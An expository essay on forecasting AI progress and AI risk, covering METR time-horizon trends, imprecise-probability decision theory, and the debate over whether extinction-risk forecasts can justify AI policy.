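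Forecasts recorded in advance are harder to adjust afterwards. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record was then about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to a little under twenty. She allowed for a faster recent trend and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and she already thought her forecast was too low. By November leading models had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which is about the level she had given a 20% chance of being exceeded.

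Registering a prediction works only if the prediction is unambiguous. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario and estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Coding horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team had shared, which contained an error. Readers who had only the graph would reasonably count this result as a miss.

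Sensitivity tables show which inputs are most worth debating. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the others. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that would shift the date of any threshold by about four months. By comparison, the choice of curve shifts the date for ten-year tasks by 27 months in the table of thresholds above.

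### What 2026 tested

The 2026 data fairly clearly settled a dispute over whether the faster trend that began around 2024 was real, showing that it was, at least on METR's tasks. If the record time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from five hours at the start of the year to about seventeen by the end, and METR has already measured more than twice that. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early in the year, had predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error made up a sizable share of compute spending. No such slowdown had appeared by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

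The year's results provide much less evidence about whether doubling times are getting shorter. METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 89 days. If it had shortened by 10% with each of the three doublings since, it would now be about 65 days, but the latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is only weak evidence against a steady 10% shortening, because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates and both are averages over longer periods.

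It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio stayed constant, performance in real work would lag the tests by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would lengthen the lag every month. He draws little on Anthropic, which has published less detailed data and may be ahead.

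METR's newer tests found a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is harder to train one this way to choose a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. A forecaster who extends the horizon from a week to a year assumes that the same methods will work for year-long projects, which involve many such choices. No measurement yet covers tasks of that length, so her credence in that assumption comes from her prior.

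## Ranges of probability in place of a single number

A forecaster who wonders whether AI's recent progress will carry over to year-long projects may feel unable to choose between 30% and 60%. Some philosophers and statisticians think that with so little evidence, she may, or even must, hold a range of credences and base her decisions on the whole range.

### Keynes's two urns

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes compared two urns, one known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and the other holding them in unknown proportions. He thought the probability of drawing a white ball was 1/2 for both urns, but that this conclusion had more "weight" for the first, meaning it was based on more relevant evidence. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

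A credence of 0.5 in both cases hides this difference. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 5% probability doesn't reveal whether she is relying on a well-tested model or a hunch.

Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference shows up in how a person would update. If she draws a white ball and puts it back, her credence that the next ball will be white stays at 1/2 for the known urn but rises to 2/3 for the unknown urn under Laplace's rule. Her conditional credences therefore reflect the weight of her evidence, even though her initial credence of 0.5 doesn't.

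Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, and this reply doesn't justify that preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a related problem from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse.

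This pattern could be a mistake, or a habit from everyday life, where someone who offers a bet may have an unfair advantage. It could also mean that a single number leaves out something that can reasonably affect a decision. Keynes himself doubted that weight had much practical significance.

### Sets of probability functions

The usual model of an imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which gives a precise credence to every claim. Philosophers compare the set to a committee, with each function as a member. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red 1/3, while the members' credences in blue range from 0 to 2/3, as do their credences in yellow. But each member's credences in blue and yellow add up to 2/3, so they all give "blue or yellow" exactly 2/3. Separate ranges for blue and yellow would not include this constraint.

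Each member of the set conditionalizes on new evidence separately. Suppose the members' credences in AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20%, and all assign some new evidence a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of catastrophe. The range then becomes 0.3% to 43%.

A person with a set of probabilities instead of a single one can't always maximize expected utility, because different probabilities in the set may rank acts differently. Under the maximality rule, she prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility on every probability in the set. For example, suppose a safety programme lowers utility by 1 unit but would prevent a catastrophe that lowers it by 100 units, and her probabilities of catastrophe range from 0.1% to 20%. Adopting the programme has higher expected utility only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so the rule permits her to adopt it or not. If the catastrophe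 would instead lower utility by 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Her whole range is above that, so adopting the programme has higher expected utility on every probability in the set, however wide the range.

Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. If the price of the programme in the first example falls from 1 unit to 0.9, someone with a credence of exactly 1% is no longer indifferent and buys it. Someone whose range runs from 0.1% to 20% remains undecided, because buying is still worthwhile at some probabilities in the range and not at others.

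### Confidence intervals and averages

People often report a range even when they have a single best estimate. A forecaster might say "35% to 45%" because her credence is 40% and she expects more thought to move it by a few points. She can still act on the 40%. With an imprecise credence, which DiGiovanni defends, a person may have no good reason to favour any number in the range, however long she thinks.

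A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a quantity, such as the share of white balls in an urn. Keynes pointed out that this kind of uncertainty can grow as evidence accumulates. Suppose a number is between 5 and 9 and is most likely to be 5 or 6. Learning that it isn't 6 or 7 adds to the weight of evidence, but the remaining possibilities are further apart.

An imprecise credence also differs from a probability distribution over other distributions, because the distributions in its set have no probabilities attached to them. A forecaster who gives each distribution a probability can average them, as she would average possible chances, and act on the resulting single credence. Without those probabilities, she has no such average to act on.

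### Halpern's objection and weighted regret

Davidson averaged many priors to get a single chance of AGI by 2036, and his reviewer Joseph Halpern objected that this discards information about confidence. Halpern wanted to distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin of unknown bias, and he doubted that Davidson had thought of every relevant factor. He also said that this chance is of little interest except as a guide to decisions. He recommended keeping the set of priors, giving each one a weight, and choosing the act that minimizes weighted regret.

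Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define the rule as follows:

1. The regret of an act in a given situation is the utility of the best available act in that situation minus the utility of the act itself.
2. For each probability function in the set, calculate the act's expected regret and multiply it by that function's weight. The highest weight is always 1.
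3. Take the largest of these products as the act's score, and choose the act with the lowest score.

Davidson replied with an example about whether to invest in AI safety. The example uses five probability functions with equal weight. Four assign probability 1 to AGI being far away, and the fifth assigns probability 1 to its being near.

| | Utility if AGI is near | Utility if AGI is far | Expected utility | Regret if near | Regret if far | Largest regret |
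|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Averaging the five functions gives a 1/5 chance that AGI is near. Investing then has an expected utility of 3/5, so a person who maximizes expected utility won't invest. A person who minimizes weighted regret will invest, because doing so lowers her largest possible regret from 2 to 1.

The example also shows a drawback of this caution, which is that with equal weights the answer would be the same whether four functions out of five put AGI far away or 99 out of 100 did. To make the majority count, the forecaster has to give the remaining function a lower weight, and she will stop investing once that weight falls below 1/2. The weights therefore matter as much as Davidson's did, and Halpern's rule doesn't specify their starting values.

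After new evidence, the rule multiplies each function's weight by the probability that function assigned to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. Suppose the "far" function assigned a probability of 100% to what happened and the "near" function assigned 40%. The weight of the "near" function drops to 0.4, which lowers the score for not investing from 2 to 0.8, and the rule now favors not investing.

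More strangely, regret depends on which options are available, a feature that *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) calls well known. Suppose the weights are equal, as they were originally, and there is a third option that yields 3 if AGI is far and −10 if it is near. The largest regret from investing rises to 3, because the person could have had 3 units in the case where AGI is far. The largest regret from not investing stays at 2, so the rule switches to not investing. Adding the third option reverses the decision even though the rule does not select that option, whose largest regret is 13. Maximality avoids this problem because it compares two acts without reference to any others.

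Davidson agreed that averaging priors is appropriate only for someone who plans to maximize expected utility. He added that comparing decision rules properly would require listing possible actions and how good each would be if AGI came at various times, which his report didn't attempt.

### Whether pausing AI would lower the risk

DiGiovanni asks whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. But research on today's models might not apply to the dangerous ones, computing power might accumulate and allow a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, and the pause might restrain only the most careful developers. Someone who has thought hard about these arguments may find that neither side is stronger, but that they aren't equally strong. If forced to guess, she might say that a pause would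 lower the risk, but that guess would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks she can reasonably suspend judgement, though he isn't confident that this is the right response to this question.

Suppose her credence that a pause would lower the risk runs from 40% to 70%, and the good a pause would do if it worked equals the harm it would do if it backfired. Maximality then permits her to support or oppose a pause. A little more evidence doesn't settle the matter. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter calling for a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If that moves her range to between 41% and 71%, she is still undecided.

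DiGiovanni objects to using the middle of the range because there is more than one middle. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pause lowers the risk only if developers comply and safety research also carries over to later models. A forecaster puts the chance that developers comply at 10% to 90%, and gives the same range for the chance that the research carries over if they do. The chance of both then runs from 1% to 81%, with a midpoint of 41%. But if she multiplies the midpoints of the two original ranges, she gets 25%. The principle of indifference has the same problem with lengths and areas.

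If many credences about the distant future are this imprecise, maximality permits many acts. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives changes population size, with long-run effects on technology, natural resources and perhaps human survival that nobody knows how to add up. Some reasonable probability functions will favour the first charity and others the second, so maximality permits a person who cares equally about everyone who will ever live to give to either.

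Critics take this as proof that something has gone wrong. DiGiovanni answers that maximality still gives sensible advice about ordinary goals, since walking blindly into traffic is dangerous under every reasonable probability function. He attributes the problem to the attempt to add up all consequences for all time, and suggests that people choose among the permitted acts for other reasons, such as a duty to stop ongoing wrongs. This position is consistent, but it greatly weakens the case for working on AI risk for anyone whose main reason is its effect on the distant future. An essay competition in August 2026 invited critiques of this line of argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) counts 76 entries and reports that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed", though the judges included DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

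### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known argument against imprecise credences. Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI before 2050 runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her Bet A and, right after she decides whether to take it, Bet B. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, and she cares only about money.

| | AGI before 2050 | No AGI before 2050 | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
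|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Maximality permits her to refuse Bet A and then to refuse Bet B. But if she refuses both she gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Someone with a single credence has no reason to refuse both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B is attractive at any credence above 40%.

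Elga argues that no rule for imprecise credences handles the case well. If the forecaster acts on the midpoint of her range, she will take at least one bet, but she will value every bet as precisely as someone whose credence is 45%, and the range was meant to avoid such precision. She might narrow her range to between 60% and 80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about AGI. Or she might refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga objects that Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered her Bet A first. If she cares only about money and could refuse Bet B when it is the only bet offered, she can also refuse it after refusing Bet A.

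Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They accept rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga hasn't shown that every imprecise rule fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind of rule forbids refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, but Bradley and Steele point out that it gives odd advice in other cases.

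The dispute depends on whether a person may let her earlier choices guide her later ones. Elga is right that someone who considers only future payoffs has no reason to treat Bet B differently after refusing Bet A. But if she can decide on both bets at once, maximality rules out refusing both, because accepting both has a higher expected value under every probability function in her set. A government that adopts its AI policies as a package is in roughly this position, so it is less exposed to Elga's problem than one that decides them year by year and can't bind its successors.

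### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can make an imprecise credence less precise, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's example involves a fair coin and a person who knows nothing about a claim X, so her credence in X runs from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He paints over the coin's own markings and tosses it in front of her, and it lands with "X" facing up.

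Before she looked, her credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so her credence in heads must equal her credence in X, which runs from 0 to 1. If "not X" had landed face up, her credence in heads would also have run from 0 to 1. So she knew before looking that either result would leave her with no useful opinion about the coin.

White argues that this violates reflection, because her credence before looking didn't match the one she expected to have afterwards. Defenders answer that every function in the set obeys reflection. If a function gives X a credence of 0.9, its credence in heads moves to 0.9 if "X" lands face up and to 0.1 if "not X" does. These results are equally likely, so the average is 1/2. The two results produce the same range of credences in heads but different sets of functions, because the functions that move up after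 one result move down after the other.

That reply answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a practical problem. Before looking, the person should pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 on heads, since its expected value is $50 under every function. After looking, its expected value is almost nothing under some functions, and maximality no longer requires her to buy it. She may therefore have a reason to avoid free information, which a person with precise credences never has in a case like this.

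Dilation can also affect forecasts of AI risk. Suppose every function in a forecaster's set gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, but the functions disagree about whether a new model that finds security flaws would be good or bad news. If their likelihood ratios run from 1/2 to 2, the news widens her range from exactly 5% to between 2.6% and 9.5%. Its absence would also widen the range, since each function's probability would move in the opposite direction. The wider range seems to fairly describe someone who doesn't know what the news means. But the example also shows that a narrow range isn't always a sign of plentiful evidence, although Keynes's urns might suggest that it is.

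### Ranges that never narrow

A forecaster who wants to be completely impartial might include every possible credence in her set, but then she would never learn anything, because evidence would never narrow the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a credence of 0.01% only to about 1%. For any value between 0 and 1, some credence in the set will move there after the update, so the set as a whole covers the same range as before.

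The same thing can happen with repeated tests. Suppose a thousand AI models pass a safety test without a failure, and each function gives its starting credence in a failure the weight of some number of earlier tests. If that number is capped at 100, the highest credence that the next model will fail drops to about 9%. If the cap is 10,000, the highest credence is still about 91%. With no cap, the range continues to run from 0 to 1.

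The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result, arguing that complete ignorance is a trivial state and nobody should expect much from a model of it. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would drop functions that gave very low probabilities to what happened, and Halpern and Leung's weights do something similar gradually. These replies all allow the forecaster to learn, but she must still exclude some functions or set some weights before the evidence arrives. Using a range therefore still requires her to choose which priors to take seriously.

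Someone who thinks it arbitrary to choose 5% over 6% should find it just as arbitrary to choose a range of 0.1% to 20% over one of 0.2% to 25%. DiGiovanni concedes this, and thinks that real credences are too vague for any exact boundary. (Lyon (2017) combines imprecision and vagueness in a single model.) He argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a number, and for many decisions he is right. If a safety programme is worth buying at any risk above 1%, changing the lower endpoint from 0.1% to 0.2% makes no difference, whereas changing a single credence from 0.9% to 1.1% reverses the decision. But if the programme is worth buying at any risk above 0.15%, the same change to the lower endpoint matters, because it moves the whole range above the threshold.

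### Whether thin evidence requires a range

People can act without having a single probability, although a common objection to ranges is that any act reveals one. The researcher Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that when it is time to act "we still have to cash out our uncertainty". But a single choice reveals very little. Someone who buys a programme that is worthwhile at any probability above 1% may have a credence of 2% or 60%, or she may be undecided and have bought it because she promised to. A pattern of choices reveals a single probability function only if she can rank every pair of options, an assumption called completeness. If she fails to rank some pairs but is otherwise consistent, a set of probability functions describes her better. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that being undecided is often the right response to poor evidence, so treating completeness as a requirement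 of rationality assumes what is in dispute.

Kaplan, James Joyce and others say that some evidence makes a precise credence unreasonable even for a person with unlimited time and computing power. Elga says that perfect rationality forbids imprecise credences. Miriam Schoenfield says that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited powers of reasoning need not have one. So even if Elga is right about perfectly rational beings, a human forecaster may still be entitled to use a range.

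It is harder to show that she must have a range. The usual argument is that she has no reason to choose 5% over 6%, and shouldn't choose without a reason. But she also has no reason to end her range at 20% instead of 21%, so a strict ban on unsupported choices would rule out ranges as well. A permissivist can add that if the evidence allows both 5% and 6%, she may adopt either. She would still be wrong to present 5% as established by the evidence, or to hide that her advice would change at 6%.

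## Track records and the public justification of risk forecasts

A forecaster can hold a reasonable prior and still have no argument to offer someone who starts from a different one. Although this hardly matters if she only wants to make up her own mind, it is a serious problem if a government wants to use her forecast to restrict what companies may build. Some of those companies will think the risk is negligible and will want to know why they should accept her number.

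In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that nobody can justify any particular probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. They concluded that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can appeal only to past cases, to a theory or to her own judgement.

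Car insurers can use past cases to estimate risk well. Their estimate for a driver might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare her with, which is a tolerable error. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can vary more than a thousandfold depending on the choice of reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of the proposed classes provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

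A theory can support a risk forecast when there are no past cases to learn from. For example, scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how quickly impacts become rarer with size and extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the AGI.

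That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

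| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The risk estimates of an AI expert near the top of the expert range and a superforecaster near the bottom of the superforecaster range differ by a factor of at least 100. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion barely moved either group. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found few quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed. They mostly found speculation, such as the suggestion that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

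The spread shows that most of these people must be far from the right answer, but not that every answer is equally unsupported. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a good reference class is a matter of degree, with coin tosses at one end, elections and wars in the middle, and AI extinction at the far end. The point at which a forecast becomes useless depends partly on what it is used for.

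### Reliability and legitimacy

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the forecasts are unreliable, meaning that they do not track the real risk. The second is that political legitimacy bars a liberal state from restricting people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public.

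A government that relied on a forecaster who refused to give reasons would fail the second test, even if she had a superb record and was reliable. Passing the test does not guarantee accuracy, since a carefully explained estimate could be wrong. The legitimacy claim also has a narrower scope, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not object when companies use these forecasts for their own decisions. They also ask for less justification for policies that impose little burden, such as preparing for economic disruption.

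A defender of regulation might say that the case against regulating AI should not rest on the legitimacy claim alone, because allowing AI development also exposes people to risk without their agreement. Someone who reasonably thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing her bears that risk whether or not she accepts it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat permission as the default and restriction as the act that needs justifying. But liberals usually let the state restrict one person's freedom to protect others from harm, and the two sides disagree about whether AI threatens such harm.

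In one place the essay uses the legitimacy claim to support the reliability claim. It lists reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, including that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A footnote sets aside the reasons they might underestimate it, mainly on the grounds that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in a political argument, but listing only the reasons for overestimation can't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

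### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who cannot explain her probability might still point to her record. For a single forecast, the Brier score is the squared error, and the logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The table shows the logarithmic score without its minus sign, so lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't happen | Log penalty if it happens |
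|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both scores are strictly proper, but they differ most in how they penalize surprises. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0, the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. The Brier penalty for the same forecast is one point, hardly more than for a forecast of 1%.

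Unlikely events usually don't happen, and when one doesn't, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get nearly the same result on both scores. Narayanan and Kapoor base an argument on this.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that the perfect one had the better score.

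The reasoning runs as follows, with ε standing for the cautious forecaster's minimum of 0.01:

1. The cautious forecaster makes errors only on events with a true probability below ε, or one event in a hundred.
2. Even on those events, the errors cost little. Averaged over all events, the perfect forecaster's advantage is about ε²/4 by the logarithmic score, or 0.000025, and about ε³/3 by the Brier score, or 0.0000003.
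3. Luck also affects the scores. The variance from one event to the next is roughly 0.1, so after N forecasts the effect of luck on the average score is about √(0.1/N).
4. Luck becomes smaller than the advantage only when N is around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives a hundred million and a trillion.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. With exact variances and the 95% standard, they become about two billion and two trillion, so the first figure is, if anything, too low.

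The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their answers are identical 99 times out of 100, and luck on those events cancels out. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score. About a thousand of these would have true probabilities below 1%, and about five of those thousand events would happen, compared with the ten that the cautious forecaster's answers implied. The two forecasters differ only on those thousand questions, so a tournament that asked mainly about rare events could omit the other 99,000.

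Larger errors can be detected from fewer forecasts. If a forecaster assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. That outcome is about 20 times as probable under the true figure as under the forecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

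But their conclusion still holds for AI extinction. To favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by 20 to 1, someone would need about 112 independent dangers of the same kind, all of which had passed harmlessly. Nobody has such a list, and skill at judging earthquakes or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the heavy penalty for missing a rare event encourages forecasters to report the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Under either score, she does best to report the average, 0.505%, which is about fifty times the lower figure. (Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that proper scores reward reporting the average.) But given her opinions, coherence requires that same credence, so the scoring rule has not inflated it.

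### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

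Individual participants did not beat either of two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change method but not the trend method. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

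The two groups did differ on AI. The table gives the average or median probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
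| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both groups expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

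The last column of the table gives likelihood ratios. Someone who began with no view about which group understood AI progress better should now favour the experts by at least 2 to 1. The first four results probably share a single cause, faster general progress in AI, so multiplying their ratios to get about 65 overstates the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more than AI experts, because past research found that training in forecasting matters more than expertise in the subject. The AI questions give some reason to doubt that this holds for AI capabilities, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. The two camps in the later adversarial collaboration largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but disagreed about what would happen then, and none of the questions answered so far tests that disagreement.

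### Whether short-run skill is evidence about 2100

Participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The organisers had hoped to use that accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust.

The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because with only 38 questions, luck affects scores enough to hide a modest correlation. A strong correlation would not have settled much either. If the most accurate participants had all put the risk at 0.1%, a critic could still have doubted that their skill extended to a question so unlike the ones they had answered. With a correlation near zero, even someone who fully trusts short-run skill cannot use these scores to favor a high or low estimate of the risk.

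Someone could instead count only the questions about AI, on which the experts did better. A sceptic could reply that the relevant skill is knowing how rarely dramatic things happen, and count the questions on which "no change" was the right answer. Each would be choosing a reference class for forecasters as freely as people choose one for AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The next large batch of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

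Short-run results can also be evidence about AI rather than about forecasters. Suppose an expert shares the median forecasts of the Institute's later panel, which were a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If she thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, her overall credence is 6%. If progress turns out to be rapid, she should move to 10%, whatever her score on other questions.

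Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones, but they add that the forecast question has to be relevant to policy. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because success in graduate exams counted as parity.

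### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Since nobody can wait until 2100 to pay out rewards, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, under which forecasters earn more the better they predict one another's forecasts. The idea is that if effort brings careful people closer to the truth, and nobody has a better clue to what the others will say, the best strategy is to work hard and report an honest estimate. Researchers tested the method on the effects of Covid-19 policies, among other things, and it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

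Narayanan and Kapoor accept those results but doubt that both assumptions hold for extinction from AI. With so little evidence available, extra effort won't bring people closer to the truth. The tournament's medians are also now public, which gives participants an easier way to predict each other's forecasts. A participant in a future tournament who privately believes the risk is 5%, but expects superforecasters to stay near 0.38%, would earn more by writing 0.4%. The forecasts might then converge even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

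### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and they reject restrictions on AI development. A reader commenting below their essay asks whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Reporting rules for AI companies would bring a net benefit of 1 unit even if there were no risk of catastrophe, and would cut any such risk by a tenth. A pause in development would do 10 units of harm but cut the risk by half.

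| Chance of catastrophe under neither policy | Expected benefit of reporting rules | Expected benefit of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −10 |
| 1% | 2 | −5 |
| 2.75% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10% | 11 | 40 |

A government that considers only policies that are worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible will choose the reporting rules. If it can adopt only one of the two policies and wants the highest expected benefit, this choice is right only when the chance of catastrophe is below 2.75%. The government is therefore assuming that the chance is below that threshold, and nobody can challenge the assumption because it is unstated.

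The choice reveals only a limit on the government's credence, not a precise value, and only if the government is trying to maximise expected benefit. A government could also reject the pause because it thinks it has no right to impose one. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore consistently refuse to give a number, as long as they rely on legitimacy. Their refusal is harder to reconcile with their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class, theory or track record behind it than the forecasts they reject.

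Another comment points out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which cannot be learned from a single probability of catastrophe. For asteroids, the baseline is the risk if people did nothing. That baseline does not work for AI, which would not exist if people did nothing. It is also unclear what "no safety measures" would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building products. An expert who says 3% may be assuming that governments will act, in which case a government that took her figure as a reason to relax would have misunderstood her. It should ask her for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without.

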